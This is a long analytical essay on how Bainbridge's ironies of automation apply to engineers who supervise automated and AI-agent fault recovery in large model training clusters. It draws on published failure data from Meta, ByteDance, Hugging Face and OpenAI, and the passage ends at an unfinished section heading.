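# Ironies of automation in operating AI training clusters

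## What Bainbridge argued and what cluster operators do

The ironies of automation are the problems that automating a job creates for the people who stay responsible for it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge named them in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft cockpits. Companies that develop large AI models now face a similar situation. They train each model on a cluster, which is thousands of accelerator chips working together, along with their network and storage. Parts of a cluster break constantly. Ordinary software already repairs many of these failures, and AI agents (language models that work over many steps with tools such as log searches and commands) are taking over diagnosis that engineers used to do.

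Suppose an agent has handled every fault in a cluster for eight months. One night the training run, the continuous job of weeks or months that trains a model, stops. The agent restarts it, it stops again, and the agent's next two explanations are wrong. An alert goes to the on-call engineer, whose turn it is to respond to incidents and who last traced a failure by hand in the spring. Has the engineer got worse at it since then? If so, does the company lose more than it would have lost before it had the agent? Failures like this will keep reaching people for a while yet. On *Incident-Arena* (2026), a test that uses realistic incidents in online services rather than training runs, the best agent succeeded in about 60% of its attempts.

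### The argument of 1983

Bainbridge starts with designers, who see the operator as unreliable and inefficient and want to remove the operator from the system. But designers can automate only the tasks they can specify, so they leave the operator with the rest, which Bainbridge calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks". They often give little thought to how to support the operator in doing them. These tasks are of two kinds, watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

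Operators take over when something is already wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual. They need manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to find the fault. An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like a novice. This also makes the fault harder to find, because a swing in the output could come from the fault or from the operator's own clumsy correction.

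Little of that applies to a training cluster, where nobody steers a run by hand, but Bainbridge's point about knowledge applies far better. People retrieve knowledge well only if they use it often. Bainbridge's example is a school subject that the reader passed an exam in and has not thought about since. People also build this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked. They understand and remember little from classroom teaching without practice.

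Engineers at the AI company Krea used to respond to a crashed run by swapping machines and hunting for a defective one, but repeated crashes taught them that simply restarting could do more good, according to a talk summary from the conference organiser AI Engineer. After a restart, runs that had repeatedly died at about an hour would last 12, 16 or 24 hours on the same machines with the same code and data. Dull, repetitive failures like these are the first thing anyone would hand to an agent. Engineers may also be more exposed to skill loss than Bainbridge's plant operators were, since *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites research from 1998 in which unused cognitive skills decayed faster than physical ones.

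An operator also has a mental picture of what the process is doing, made up more of predictions and half-made decisions than of raw readings. This picture takes time to form, so plant operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn how the plant was behaving. An operator who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time and acts on very little information.

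Bainbridge thinks it is humanly impossible for an operator to stay alert by watching closely. Vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a source where very little happens. Operators therefore need an alarm to detect problems, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not settle this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators also cannot check the computer's decisions as they happen, because the computer was given the job for its ability to decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can.

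Automation can also "camouflage" a developing fault by compensating for it until it can no longer be controlled. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes an example from a cluster of 504 GPUs, the most common type of accelerator chip. When a row of a GPU's memory goes bad, the hardware can move the data to a spare row. On one chip it did this 254 times over 55 days, slowly at first and then rapidly, without producing an error code. Then the server stopped recognising the chip and the operators had to replace it. NVIDIA, the manufacturer, advises that operators can ignore errors of this type because the hardware corrects them. The only warning was the trend in these errors, and nothing drew anyone's attention to it.

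Put these steps together and automation that works well makes its own failures harder to handle. In a plant where alarms go off all day, operators get plenty of practice as part of their normal work. Where the automation rarely needs help they get almost none, and so the most successful systems may need the greatest spending on training. (The remedies that Bainbridge considers range from a short spell of manual control in each shift to simulators.)

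The first people to monitor an automatic plant used to run it by hand. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated systems of the time were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. If that is right, the early record of any automation makes it look better than it is. Almost every engineer who now supervises an agent in a training cluster learned the work before there were agents, so a good first year or two would be weak evidence of how well the arrangement will work in the tenth.

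Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on a few strands of research and on observation of particular plants. It does not measure how much skill operators lose or the consequences of that loss. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation ... still going strong at 30?*, revisited it with case studies from three fields and found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. They relied on published cases, which they acknowledge cannot show how widespread the problem is. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, object to the habit of treating people as components. Training, procedures and automation are all meant to reduce variation in how people work, but Hollnagel and Dekker argue that systems mostly function because people vary what they do to cover gaps in the design. Cluster operators make the assumption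 they object to when they plan an on-call rota as if the engineer were a backup part that works equally well whenever the agent fails.

### When the process can simply stop

Bainbridge qualifies this argument in a way that later retellings tend to omit. When shutting down is simple and inexpensive, the straightforward answer is to do it automatically, so that no one has to take over a running process in a hurry. The problems arise when someone must keep the process going because of its complexity, the cost of stopping or some other reason. An aircraft in the air is a clear example.

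Bainbridge also argues that the choice between manual and automatic shutdown depends on how quickly a process can fail. Manual shutdown is enough if the process can safely continue without intervention for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. A process that can fail within seconds, such as a pressurised water reactor, needs an automatic response because a person can't react in time. If nobody can make that response reliable, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advises against building the system.

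Placing a training run on this scale requires knowing how a cluster works and what happens when part of it breaks.

### How a cluster runs, breaks and restarts

A cluster trains a model in steps. In each step the chips do their share of the calculation, exchange results over the network, update the model and move on together. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) explains that a step therefore goes no faster than the slowest process it depends on, and stops if any of those processes stops. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), in which Meta counted 466 interruptions over 54 days of training, likewise notes that the failure of a single GPU may force a restart of the whole job. Failures become more frequent as clusters grow. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* uses the example of a chip that fails on average once in 50,000 hours, or about six years. In a cluster of 100,000 such chips, one fails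 every half hour on average.

A training run can recover from a machine failure by using a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state from which training can start again. In the simplest form of recovery, engineers replace the broken machine with a spare and relaunch from the latest checkpoint. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports using this method, with 60 machines in use and four in reserve. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) divides the relaunch into stages: new processes start on the chips, connect to one another, load the saved model, and then repeat whatever training the run had done since the save.

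Repeating the lost training can take longer than restarting the run. The run on Lablup's cluster saved a checkpoint every 2.2 hours for most of the period, so a failure threw away about an hour of training on average. Loading the data and the checkpoint took another half hour. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a larger run, on 6,144 GPUs, that went through 103 recoveries in 21.9 days, or about five a day. Training typically resumed within ten minutes, but the cluster then needed most of an hour to get back to full speed, so the company estimates that a typical restart loses roughly an hour.

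People get involved only at certain points. At Reflection AI, software sends an alert when a failed job has not recovered by itself within an expected time, or when the loss (a measure of the model's error) or the gradients (the corrections that training applies to the model) jump far from their recent average. Two people are on call at a time, and shifts change every 24 hours with a handover meeting. They record each failure, restart and fix in a shared logbook that later shifts can search. This is a sensible response to Bainbridge's point about the operator's picture of the current state, at least for the parts of that picture that can be written down.

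In one long stage of the same project, in which the model learned from its own attempts at tasks, Reflection AI recorded 99 failures. Automation resolved 89 of them. In two others it failed and people restored service, in seven something interrupted the automatic recovery, and the record of the remaining one is unclear. Automation therefore left few incidents for people to resolve, though those were not necessarily easy.

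The hard part is usually finding out what broke. Because the machines run in lockstep, a problem on one affects all the others, and thousands of working chips show the same symptom as the faulty one. If one process hangs, the rest wait for it, and the first to report a timeout may well be one that was waiting. Wang cites a report from a production cluster in which engineers who searched by hand took more than half an hour on average to find the faulty machine, and sometimes days. Software can make the fault even harder to find. For a time, a bug in the communication library on Reflection AI's cluster kept the error from a broken network card from reaching the training program, so the job hung until a watchdog timer killed it.

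In such a case, an engineer contributes diagnostic skill, the ability to work out the cause of a failure from incomplete evidence. In one difficult case that Lablup describes, a run on 60 machines took more than eight hours to start, although tests on two to four machines had shown no major problem. The application logs showed only a delay, and each machine's storage traffic looked unremarkable. Teams from several companies found the cause only when they put measurements from the application, the scheduler, the network and the storage on one timeline. All 60 machines were making small scattered reads at once, which overwhelmed the part of the storage system that keeps track of files. After the repair, the run started in less than eight minutes.

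### Between the plant and the aircraft

A training run can stop safely because the latest checkpoint is saved on disk and a stopped run does not deteriorate while people think. That puts the on-call engineer in a much better position than a pilot. Bainbridge ends by remarking that people can be impressive problem solvers when they work without time pressure, and halting a cluster removes at least the physical kind of pressure. For a routine failure of a known kind with a known remedy, the shutdown condition more or less holds, since the software can stop the run and it can start again after the part is swapped.

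But every hour that a run the size of Reflection AI's stands still wastes 6,144 GPU-hours, which costs money and puts pressure on the engineer. Restarting doesn't always help, either. Kim and colleagues cite two studies of how often restarting on the same hardware cleared the failure. It did so in 22.7% of cases in a study of large jobs at ByteDance, and in 73% in a study on 256 GPUs. The difference presumably reflects what was breaking as much as how the teams counted. Automatic restarts waste time when the cause persists. At Lablup, after more than 25 hours of successful training, one automatic sequence failed 30 times in a row because nothing had changed between attempts.

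Silent errors are the worst case for the shutdown condition, because they make a run's results wrong without stopping it, and nobody stops a run that seems healthy. Wrong numbers from one chip enter the shared result, the next update builds them into the model, and the next checkpoint saves them. Wang points out that restarting from the newest checkpoint may then bring the damage back, while restarting from a much older one discards good work. In this case the engineer's position is close to that of Bainbridge's operator after all, because the fault stays hidden while the process keeps running.

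So the ironies apply unevenly. They have little grip where a restart cures the failure, and most where somebody has to understand it first.

### Two claims

Medicine has terms for two ways automation could reduce skill. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, which credits Berzin and Topol with introducing the terms together, defines deskilling as the erosion of an existing capability and never-skilling as the failure to develop one because AI does the thinking that would have built it. In a cluster team, deskilling would affect veterans and never-skilling would affect new hires, who might never trace a hang by hand. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in general, also raises the possibility that users will never acquire the skills they would need to step in.

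Either process would lower a team's diagnostic skill under partial automation, where machines handle some incidents and people remain responsible for the rest. The skill claim is that partial AI automation does erode engineers' diagnostic skill. The fragility claim is that this erosion makes labs lose more in novel incidents, which are those whose cause or remedy is not in the team's records or procedures.

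A loss of skill harms a lab only if recovery depends on that skill. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes workers losing familiarity with the tasks they supervise and adds that this "can degrade organisational resilience over time". The second claim may be true, but it is easy to infer from the first and needs its own evidence.

An imaginary lab has ten novel incidents a year. Before it had an agent, its engineers needed two hours to find the cause of each, and a restart took another hour. After two years with the agent, they need four hours to find the cause, so the skill claim is true of this lab. If they must find the cause before they can restart, training stops for 50 hours a year instead of 30, and the fragility claim is true as well. If they can instead remove every suspect machine, restart at once on spares, and look for the cause on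 the removed machines afterwards, training stops for ten hours a year, no matter how long the diagnosis takes.

Real clusters sometimes work like this. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a design principle of isolating faults quickly without insisting on locating them precisely. When a run hangs, the system may remove a whole group of machines, including healthy ones, and resume training before anyone knows the cause. This works only if the fault is in the machines it removes. If the fault is in the training code, the spares fail in the same way because they run the same code. If going back to an earlier version doesn't fix the problem, engineers still have to spend the four hours on diagnosis.

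## Failures that automation leaves to people at Meta and ByteDance

By 2024, software without language models had taken over most repair work on the largest training runs. Meta has published enough figures to estimate how often its engineers still had to diagnose a failure themselves, and ByteDance has described step by step how its software repairs a run. Neither company tested whether its engineers got worse at diagnosis, but their reports show how little practice engineers were still getting before AI agents arrived, and so how much more agents could take away.

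### Restarting by hand

In late 2021 Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on 992 GPUs. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures over two months. Each time, engineers paused the run, ran diagnostic tests, removed the machines that failed and resumed from the last checkpoint. Meta replaced more than 100 machines in all. From the difference between the number of machines replaced and the number of manual restarts, the paper infers that software restarted the run at least 70 times, so people handled about a third of the restarts.

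Meta also released the 114-page logbook that the run's on-call engineers kept. The run lasted 63 days, from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, according to *OPT-175B*, a reference page on the model. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a chapter of course notes on machine learning, quotes some of the logbook's entries. Many are as terse as "We need to swap out 68", and one puts the cost of idle machines at $2,500 an hour. According to the course notes, the team spent large parts of the day watching the training curves and responding to them. Engineers who work this way already understand the current state of the process, which Bainbridge's plant operators came in early to learn.

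The 35 manual restarts in 63 days averaged one every 1.8 days. Zhang and colleagues do not give the size of the rota, but if eight people shared it, each would do a restart about every two weeks.

These restarts probably taught the engineers little about diagnosis once they knew the routine, because they relied on tests to find the faults. They learned more from the run's other problem: the loss kept rising sharply when it should have been falling. They noticed that this tended to coincide with a collapse in a scaling factor that keeps very small numbers from vanishing, and a spike in the size of the values in the model's last layer. They used this pattern to choose a checkpoint, then restarted from it with smaller corrections at each step. They also tried a simpler method of updating the model, but switched back when progress flattened out. Because the run kept going wrong, the engineers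 learned through use and feedback, as Bainbridge describes.

The run that taught them this was up for only 52% to 59% of the time, by the reference page's arithmetic. Even so, manual restarts remained common elsewhere. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found that developers usually restarted interrupted jobs by hand because training frameworks had no automatic recovery. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a project in which someone had to submit a new job after every error, though it adds that the scheduler can chain jobs together to avoid much of this. Engineers on such a project restart jobs often, but resubmitting a job is clerical work that gives them hardly any practice in finding faults.

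### Three cases in 54 days

Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions over 54 days, of which 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected, or about one unexpected interruption every three hours. Only three interruptions needed "significant manual intervention", and automation handled the rest. The share that people had to handle had dropped from about a third to less than 1%. The cluster spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

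Three cases in 54 days is one every 18 days. On the same assumed rota of eight, each engineer would get one every 144 days, or nearly five months, which is ten times the interval for OPT-175B. At least five of the eight would have gone the whole 54 days without one. If cases kept arriving at that rate and at random, an engineer would average two or three a year and have a roughly 8% chance of going a full year with none. These figures depend heavily on how a team organises its shifts. If two people were on call at a time, as at Reflection AI, and both worked on every case, the interval would be 72 days.

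The tenfold difference is probably an overestimate. Meta does not define significant manual intervention, and some of the manual restarts of 2021 might not have qualified. Engineers on Llama 3 also did diagnostic work that the figure seems to leave out. For instance, a working but slow GPU can look like a network problem. Meta's software listed the most suspicious communications, and the engineers could usually find the slow GPU by investigating the first few. They also traced a daily variation of 1% to 2% in training speed to the midday heat.

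Meta's engineers wrote these tools. To write a program that finds the cause of a hang, they had to think through how hangs spread, and they presumably remember much of what they worked out. Someone who joins two years later and only reads the program's output lacks that experience, and the three cases in 54 days would be a poor substitute. So the drop in practice should, at least at first, matter more for never-skilling, where new engineers don't learn the skill, than for deskilling, where experienced engineers lose it.

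Engineers lost some of their practice for reasons unrelated to automation. Llama 3's training settings were so stable that the loss rarely spiked, and the engineers never had to step in to correct it. Such interventions had been the most instructive part of the work on OPT-175B, and they stopped because people had learned how to train large models.

Nobody would want to go back to handling these failures by hand, either. If people had handled a third of Llama 3's unexpected failures, they would have had about 140 cases in 54 days, and each of the eight people would have had one every three days, at any hour of the day or night. Most would have been broken parts. An AI agent that swaps out a broken GPU at Meta takes over work that ordinary software was already doing, so it doesn't reduce the engineers' practice. It reduces their practice only if it takes the hard cases, which were already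 very few.

### A failure every 18 minutes

On 100,000 GPUs, people could not keep up with restarts. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports that Meta sees a failure every 18 minutes at that scale, a figure described as an estimate in one place and production data in another. The usual method, restarting the whole run, takes up to ten minutes. At ten minutes per restart, the cluster would train for eight of every 18 minutes, or 44% of the time.

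Meta gets around this by training several copies of the model side by side. Each copy has thousands of GPUs and its own share of the data, and the copies exchange their corrections after every step. When a machine fails, only its own copy stops, and the others carry on while that copy restarts and catches up. This cuts the stall to three minutes and raises the useful share to 80%. It also makes diagnosis less urgent. If an engineer needs an hour to understand a fault that affects one copy, the rest of the run can continue in the meantime, so lost skill would cost the lab less. (That holds only for faults that stay inside one copy. A bug in the training code would affect them all.)

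When a training run stalls, Meta's software looks for the faulty machine by tracing which GPUs are waiting for which others. GPUs exchange data in operations called collectives, which finish only when every GPU in a group has taken part. Every 5 to 20 seconds, the software gathers records of these operations from all the GPUs. If the run hangs, it builds a graph in which each unfinished collective points to the one it is waiting for, and follows the arrows to a collective that is not waiting for any other. It then builds a second graph, of the GPUs in that collective. The records show which GPUs never joined and which joined but made no progress, and the GPU at the end of this chain is the one that all the others are waiting for. If the run is slow but not stuck, the software looks for the GPU that spends the least time in collectives, because the last GPU to arrive does not wait for the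 others.

One full analysis takes less than five seconds, even on more than 32,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues tested the tool by deliberately causing about 1,500 faults that made jobs of several hundred GPUs hang. The tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases, and in the rest it produced a short list that included it. The team knew how to cause all of these faults, so the result is weak evidence of how well the tool handles faults nobody has thought of. The tool also doesn't determine what is wrong with the server.

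Automation leaves engineers the harder failures. Salpekar and colleagues classify the 678 unexpected interruptions of a job on about 32,000 GPUs and report that automation often handled them well. The exceptions were 37 interruptions involving numerical errors in the model, including silent errors that the team found only when it evaluated the model. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, in investigations that took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had suddenly jumped above ten million. The engineers used the position of these parameters in the model to identify the server that held them, then confirmed with diagnostic tools that it was faulty.

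The practice interval for this job can also be roughly estimated. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, so if each server holds eight GPUs, as is usual for this kind of machine, the 678 interruptions correspond to about 74 days of training. Assuming one investigation for each bad machine, there would be seven in that time, and each member of a rota of eight would get one every 84 days. This is more practice than the Llama 3 figures imply, and each investigation would teach an engineer far more than swapping a part. Seven investigations may be an undercount, because people may also have worked on some of the 48 interruptions from software bugs and the seven of unknown cause.

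The same figures bear on the fragility claim. Seven bad machines caused 37 interruptions, about five each on average, presumably because each machine stayed in service until someone identified it. If so, slower diagnosis would have led to more interruptions. For this kind of fault, the lab's losses do depend on diagnostic skill, and spare machines would not have helped until the engineers knew which ones to replace.

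After these investigations, Meta's engineers used what they had learned to build another tool. It repeats a short piece of training on a single server with the sources of randomness switched off. A healthy server produces the same result every time, so any difference reveals a fault. Engineers who later face this kind of fault may only have to run the tool, and could learn much less than the first investigators did.

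New kinds of fault keep appearing. Faulty GPU computation was once Meta's most common hardware problem but now ranks fourth, partly because of earlier fixes. Faults in devices attached to each server's internal connections were negligible in the previous hardware version but now cause 18% of interruptions. Some of these faults came from a firmware bug that locked storage drives into read-only mode. Automation could remove the affected servers, but presumably a person had to work out that the firmware was the cause.

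### ByteDance's order of repairs

ByteRobust, the system Wan and colleagues describe, goes further than Meta's tracing tool because it also chooses and carries out the repair, mostly by trying remedies in a fixed order. During training, it checks the network, the GPUs and the operating systems every few seconds. If a GPU disappears or a disk fails, it removes that machine at once and restarts on a spare. It waits for a second alert before acting on a network problem, because many clear up by themselves.

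If a training run crashes with no obvious cause, ByteRobust keeps it stopped and tests the GPUs in each machine, then the connections between those GPUs, then the connections to neighbouring machines. If every machine passes, the system treats the fault as temporary and restarts the run. If the run fails again, the system treats the engineers' latest changes to the training code as the likely cause and restores an earlier version.

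ByteRobust's last resort is replay. It divides the machines into groups, runs a reduced version of the job on each group to see which one fails, then regroups the machines and repeats the test. With 24 machines, for example, it might use six groups of four and find the fault first among machines 12 to 15, then among machines 1, 7, 13 and 19. Only machine 13 is in both groups, so the system removes it.

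Across 19 large training jobs, removing a machine after a live check resolved 32.52% of failures, retrying resolved 22.70%, going back to earlier code 9.20%, and replay 1.23%. These add up to about two thirds, and Wan and colleagues don't break down the rest. It presumably includes machines that failed a test while the run was stopped, hangs that the system handled another way, and failures that people had to solve. On a three-month run with 9,600 GPUs, the share of time spent on productive training reached 97%.

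These results are not enough to calculate a practice interval like the ones for Meta. Wan and colleagues list 300 incidents from two production runs and the mechanism that resolved each, but the list covers only incidents that ByteRobust resolved, so the number it handed to engineers is unknown. ByteRobust's repairs took about a minute and a half on average for errors in the software layer that runs programs on the GPUs, but 71 minutes, and sometimes two hours, when the run had produced an invalid number.

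ByteRobust responds to failures with a fixed sequence of steps, which replaces the judgement an engineer would otherwise practise. In one month, 62 incidents on ByteDance's larger jobs involved a program trying to access memory it wasn't allowed to use. The training code caused 41 of them and the infrastructure caused 21. An engineer facing such a crash has to weigh the evidence for each cause, whereas ByteRobust can test the machines, retry and then change the code until something works.

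Engineers at ByteDance still interrupt training often, but mostly to improve it. Over three months, changes to code or data accounted for 17.3% of all incidents on the company's platform. To save time, ByteRobust holds non-urgent changes until the next failure, for up to 24 hours by default, and applies them during the recovery. But the run may then restart with new code and a new machine at the same time, and if it fails again, either could be the cause.

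Sometimes the repair system itself caused the problem. One run slowed down for no apparent reason, and the team traced this to a diagnostic program that had removed a lock on the GPUs' clock speed, which left them running too slowly. Running more diagnostics would not have helped, because somebody had to suspect the diagnostic program, and that requires knowing what it does to a machine.

### Removing machines without finding the fault

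ByteRobust handles hangs differently, because a hung run writes nothing to its logs. It takes a stack trace, which lists the functions a process is currently running, from every training process. Most healthy processes will be waiting at the same point, so it treats the largest sets of identical traces as healthy and the others as suspect. It then looks for a group of machines that the suspects share, such as those holding successive parts of one copy of the model, and removes the whole group. On a run with 9,600 GPUs, such a group has eight machines. Typically only one or two are faulty, so the system also removes six or seven good ones.

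Wan and colleagues justify this by noting that GPU time is the most expensive resource in a cluster, and that thousands of GPUs may sit idle while someone looks for the exact fault. In one of their cases, diagnosing a hang by hand took more than an hour and a half. On 9,600 GPUs, an hour and a half of idling wastes 14,400 GPU-hours. The eight machines, which hold 64 GPUs in total, would have to stay out of use for more than nine days to waste as much. The choice is hard to dispute on those terms, even for someone worried about engineers' skills.

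But an engineer can learn very little from the repair. The record shows that the run hung, that the system removed eight machines and that training resumed. The fault may not even have been in those machines, since the restart alone may have cured it. Nobody had a hypothesis about the cause that the repair could test, so it gave none of the feedback that Bainbridge thought people learn from. Engineers get a better lead when ByteRobust goes back to earlier code. It does that when the logs point to a particular part of the code, or when the run has failed again after a restart or the removal of a machine. If the run then works, the new code probably caused the failure, and the engineers responsible can look for the bug while training continues.

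Engineers can still examine the machines that ByteRobust removes. When one run hung during model evaluation, the system replaced six machines and restarted the run. The team then stress-tested the removed machines in the background for several days and found that two had defective GPU cores. Engineers may learn more this way than by tracing a hang in the middle of the night, because they have time to think and get a definite answer. But the lab no longer needs that answer to resume the run, so a busy team could send all six machines away for replacement and never find out what was wrong.

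More precise tools make it easier to repair a fault quickly and still learn its cause. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes software that ByteDance uses to trace a stall to a single GPU, and presents it as an alternative to replacing a group of machines and restarting until the problem returns. For each network connection, the software counts how many pieces of data the GPU has prepared, how many the network card has sent and how many have arrived. If the GPU has prepared more than the card has sent, the problem is probably in the network or at the receiving end. If everything the GPU prepared has arrived and nothing more is coming, the GPU itself is the likely cause. An engineer can follow this reasoning, check it against the records and use it again on a different fault.

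In November and December 2024 the software detected 13,221 interruptions and carried out 1,253 analyses, of which 705 identified a single suspicious network connection. Deng and colleagues could not establish the true cause of every fault in production, so nobody knows how often the analyses were right. They add that finding deeper causes, such as a broken component or a software bug, often still requires other tools or a person. In one case the software identified a slow GPU, and tests after its removal ruled out memory as the cause. Anyone investigating further had one GPU to examine instead of eight machines, and no training run was waiting for the result.

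## Two silent training bugs and how people found them

Meta and ByteDance automated the handling of failures that mostly stop a run or slow it down, so software can detect them. Silent errors are harder to detect and can be much harder to trace. Engineers have publicly described how they found two such errors, and their accounts show what diagnostic skill involves in practice.

### A model that learned too slowly

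Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company, which publishes open AI models, trained SmolLM3, a language model with three billion parameters. Training took nearly a month on 384 GPUs. Before the engineers ran into the silent bug, they dealt with some problems that were easy to see.

Training speed dropped steeply within hours of launch. The engineers suspected hardware and found that the drops coincided with slow disk reads, which occurred because the shared storage was running out of room and evicting parts of the dataset. They copied the data onto every machine, but sharp drops continued. They then ran the job on a single machine and saw the same drops whichever machine they chose, which ruled hardware out. The remaining difference from their earlier test runs was the planned number of training steps, and when they reduced it, the drops shrank. This led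 them to the program that feeds data to the GPUs. It was building an index that grew with every step.

They replaced it with the program from their previous model, and the loss became noisier. This reminded them of a bug from a few years earlier, when their code had shuffled whole documents but not the pieces of text within a batch. They checked the replacement and found that it read each document straight through, so one long, low-quality file could fill a batch. They reshuffled the data and started again.

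For two days everything looked normal. Then, about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) into training, the engineers compared SmolLM3's test scores with those of their previous model, SmolLM2, at the same point. SmolLM3 was doing worse, although it had almost twice as many parameters and better data. Its loss was falling and its scores were rising, but too slowly.

The engineers had already tested their changes to the model's design and data in small runs, so they looked for untested differences in the training software. The most obvious was tensor parallelism, which splits the model's weights (the numbers it learns) across several GPUs. SmolLM2 fitted on one GPU, but SmolLM3 needed two. Nobody had thought to test the splitting, because the small runs at three billion parameters had also used it and given sensible results. But those runs only compared affected models with each other,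 so they could not expose the bug.

To isolate the effect of splitting the model across GPUs, the engineers shrank the SmolLM3 design to 1.7 billion parameters so that it fitted on one GPU, and trained it both split and whole. The split version had consistently higher loss and lower test scores. The engineers then read the splitting code, compared the two versions' weights, and found a mistake in the random seed.

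A model's weights start as random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. The same seed always produces the same numbers. With tensor parallelism, each GPU generates the numbers for its own share of the model. SmolLM3's training code gave both GPUs the same seed, so the two shares started out alike. A layer with eight units, four on each GPU, would start with four distinct units and a duplicate of each, instead of eight different units. Duplicates react to the data in the same way and tend to receive the same corrections, so they add little to what the model can learn. SmolLM3 still learned, but only about as well as the smaller SmolLM2.

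The engineers fixed this by adding each GPU's position number to the seed. When they repeated the comparison, the split and whole versions matched. To check for other bugs, they also trained the SmolLM2 and SmolLM3 designs at three billion parameters. Both did better than the original SmolLM2, and SmolLM3's design did best, as it should have from the beginning.

Hugging Face found and fixed the bug within a day of noticing the gap. It restarted the run from the beginning, because otherwise the model would probably have been no better than SmolLM2 despite taking almost twice the compute to train. The run processed about 13,750 tokens a second, which must be per GPU if the whole run took less than a month. At that speed, 384 GPUs take about 53 hours to process a trillion tokens, so the restart threw away about 20,000 GPU-hours, or 9% of the planned run. If nobody had compared the scores until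 the end, the company would have wasted about 220,000 GPU-hours.

The engineers knew how quickly a model of this size should improve, and which parts of their setup they had never tested, from training SmolLM2 and running their own experiments, not from any alarm. Much of this knowledge was on record in saved checkpoints, test results and settings. An AI agent with access to those records could have listed the differences between the two setups, launched the paired runs and compared the weights faster than people did, although it could not have made the test models train any faster. If someone had thought to ask, it could also have compared the two models' scores at every checkpoint and perhaps caught the problem well before a trillion tokens.

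### One rare bug with several symptoms

In April 2025 OpenAI published a recorded conversation in which staff discussed training its language model GPT-4.5. During the run, engineers were investigating several problems with different symptoms and voted on the most likely cause. According to Deciphr AI's summary of the recording, *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a participant said the explanation that proved right "got the least votes".

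The cause was a function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, an open-source library for machine learning. OpenAI mostly ran its own GPU programs and used PyTorch's only for minor operations. Hamamoto (2026) explains in *Behind GPT-4.5* that the function accessed the wrong part of memory, but only on certain data and along a rarely used path through the code. The team first suspected its own, more complex programs, which was reasonable because so many people use PyTorch to add numbers that anyone would expect them to have found such a bug already.

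An engineer found the bug by reading the code and noticing that OpenAI's run used a code path that most users probably never use. According to Deciphr AI, fixing it resolved all the outstanding bugs, including ones that had seemed unrelated.

Weights & Biases, which makes tools for tracking AI training, describes the result of the bug as "silent correctness failures", but the bug also caused a crash once every hundred or thousand steps. The staff said that such a crash is very easy to dismiss, but that they refused to tolerate it. Software that restarts a run after every crash is another way for automation to camouflage a fault, because it makes the crash even easier to dismiss.

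Staff told this story afterwards in a conversation their own company published, so it is weaker evidence than Hugging Face's comparisons and published code. If the story is accurate, the engineers' experience made them take a rare crash seriously, which no alarm would have done, but it also led most of them to suspect the wrong programs. An AI agent might well have ranked PyTorch last too, but that would have mattered less, because it could have read the dull parts of the code much faster and tested the unpopular explanations alongside the popular ones.

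Engineers can also make the opposite mistake and see one cause where there are two. OpenAI has described how its team did this while investigating crashes in Rockset, a database that helps ChatGPT search a workspace's documents. The team had been treating two separate problems as one and trying to solve them by reasoning alone (InfoQ, 2026). It made progress once it had complete data on the crashes, and it thought collecting that data mattered more than clever reading of the code or deep knowledge of the details. Agents are well suited to collecting data, so some of what looks like diagnostic skill in these cases may be patience that a machine could supply.

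### Suspecting that something is wrong

When a run crashes, the on-call engineer learns that there is a fault and roughly when it appeared. With a silent error, someone has to suspect a fault before diagnosis can begin, and to do that they need an expectation of how the run should behave. Bainbridge thought that operators' mental pictures consisted largely of such predictions. Hugging Face's engineers knew what to expect because they had trained SmolLM2. A newcomer who had only read an agent's reports could have seen the falling loss and rising scores and concluded that the run was fine.

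Engineers also need to judge which suspicions to pursue. One OpenAI staff member, quoted by Deciphr AI, compared interpreting a run's noisy signals to "reading tea leaves". The staff estimated that when a run looked really bad, it turned out to be fine about half the time. Investigating every odd curve wastes time and GPUs, but an engineer who waits for certainty may lose weeks of training. People presumably learn which suspicions to pursue by watching many runs and finding out how they ended, and they lose that practice if an agent does the watching.

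For SmolLM3, a delay in noticing the bug would have wasted more compute than a delay in tracing it. An extra day of diagnosis with the cluster idle would have wasted another 9,200 GPU-hours, while noticing the gap a week later would have wasted 64,500. Spare machines would not have helped, since they would have run the same code. The fragility claim is therefore more plausible for silent errors than for crashes, provided it covers the ability to notice faults as well as to trace them.

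Software can catch some silent faults. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool at ByteDance that checks the data GPUs exchange during training for inconsistencies. It detected 21 machines that were silently producing wrong numbers, all of which had passed the manufacturers' health checks. Such a tool would leave fewer of these faults for an alert engineer to find. But this kind of check looks for machines that compute incorrectly, and Hugging Face's GPUs were running the code as written.

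### Bugs that are new to experts too

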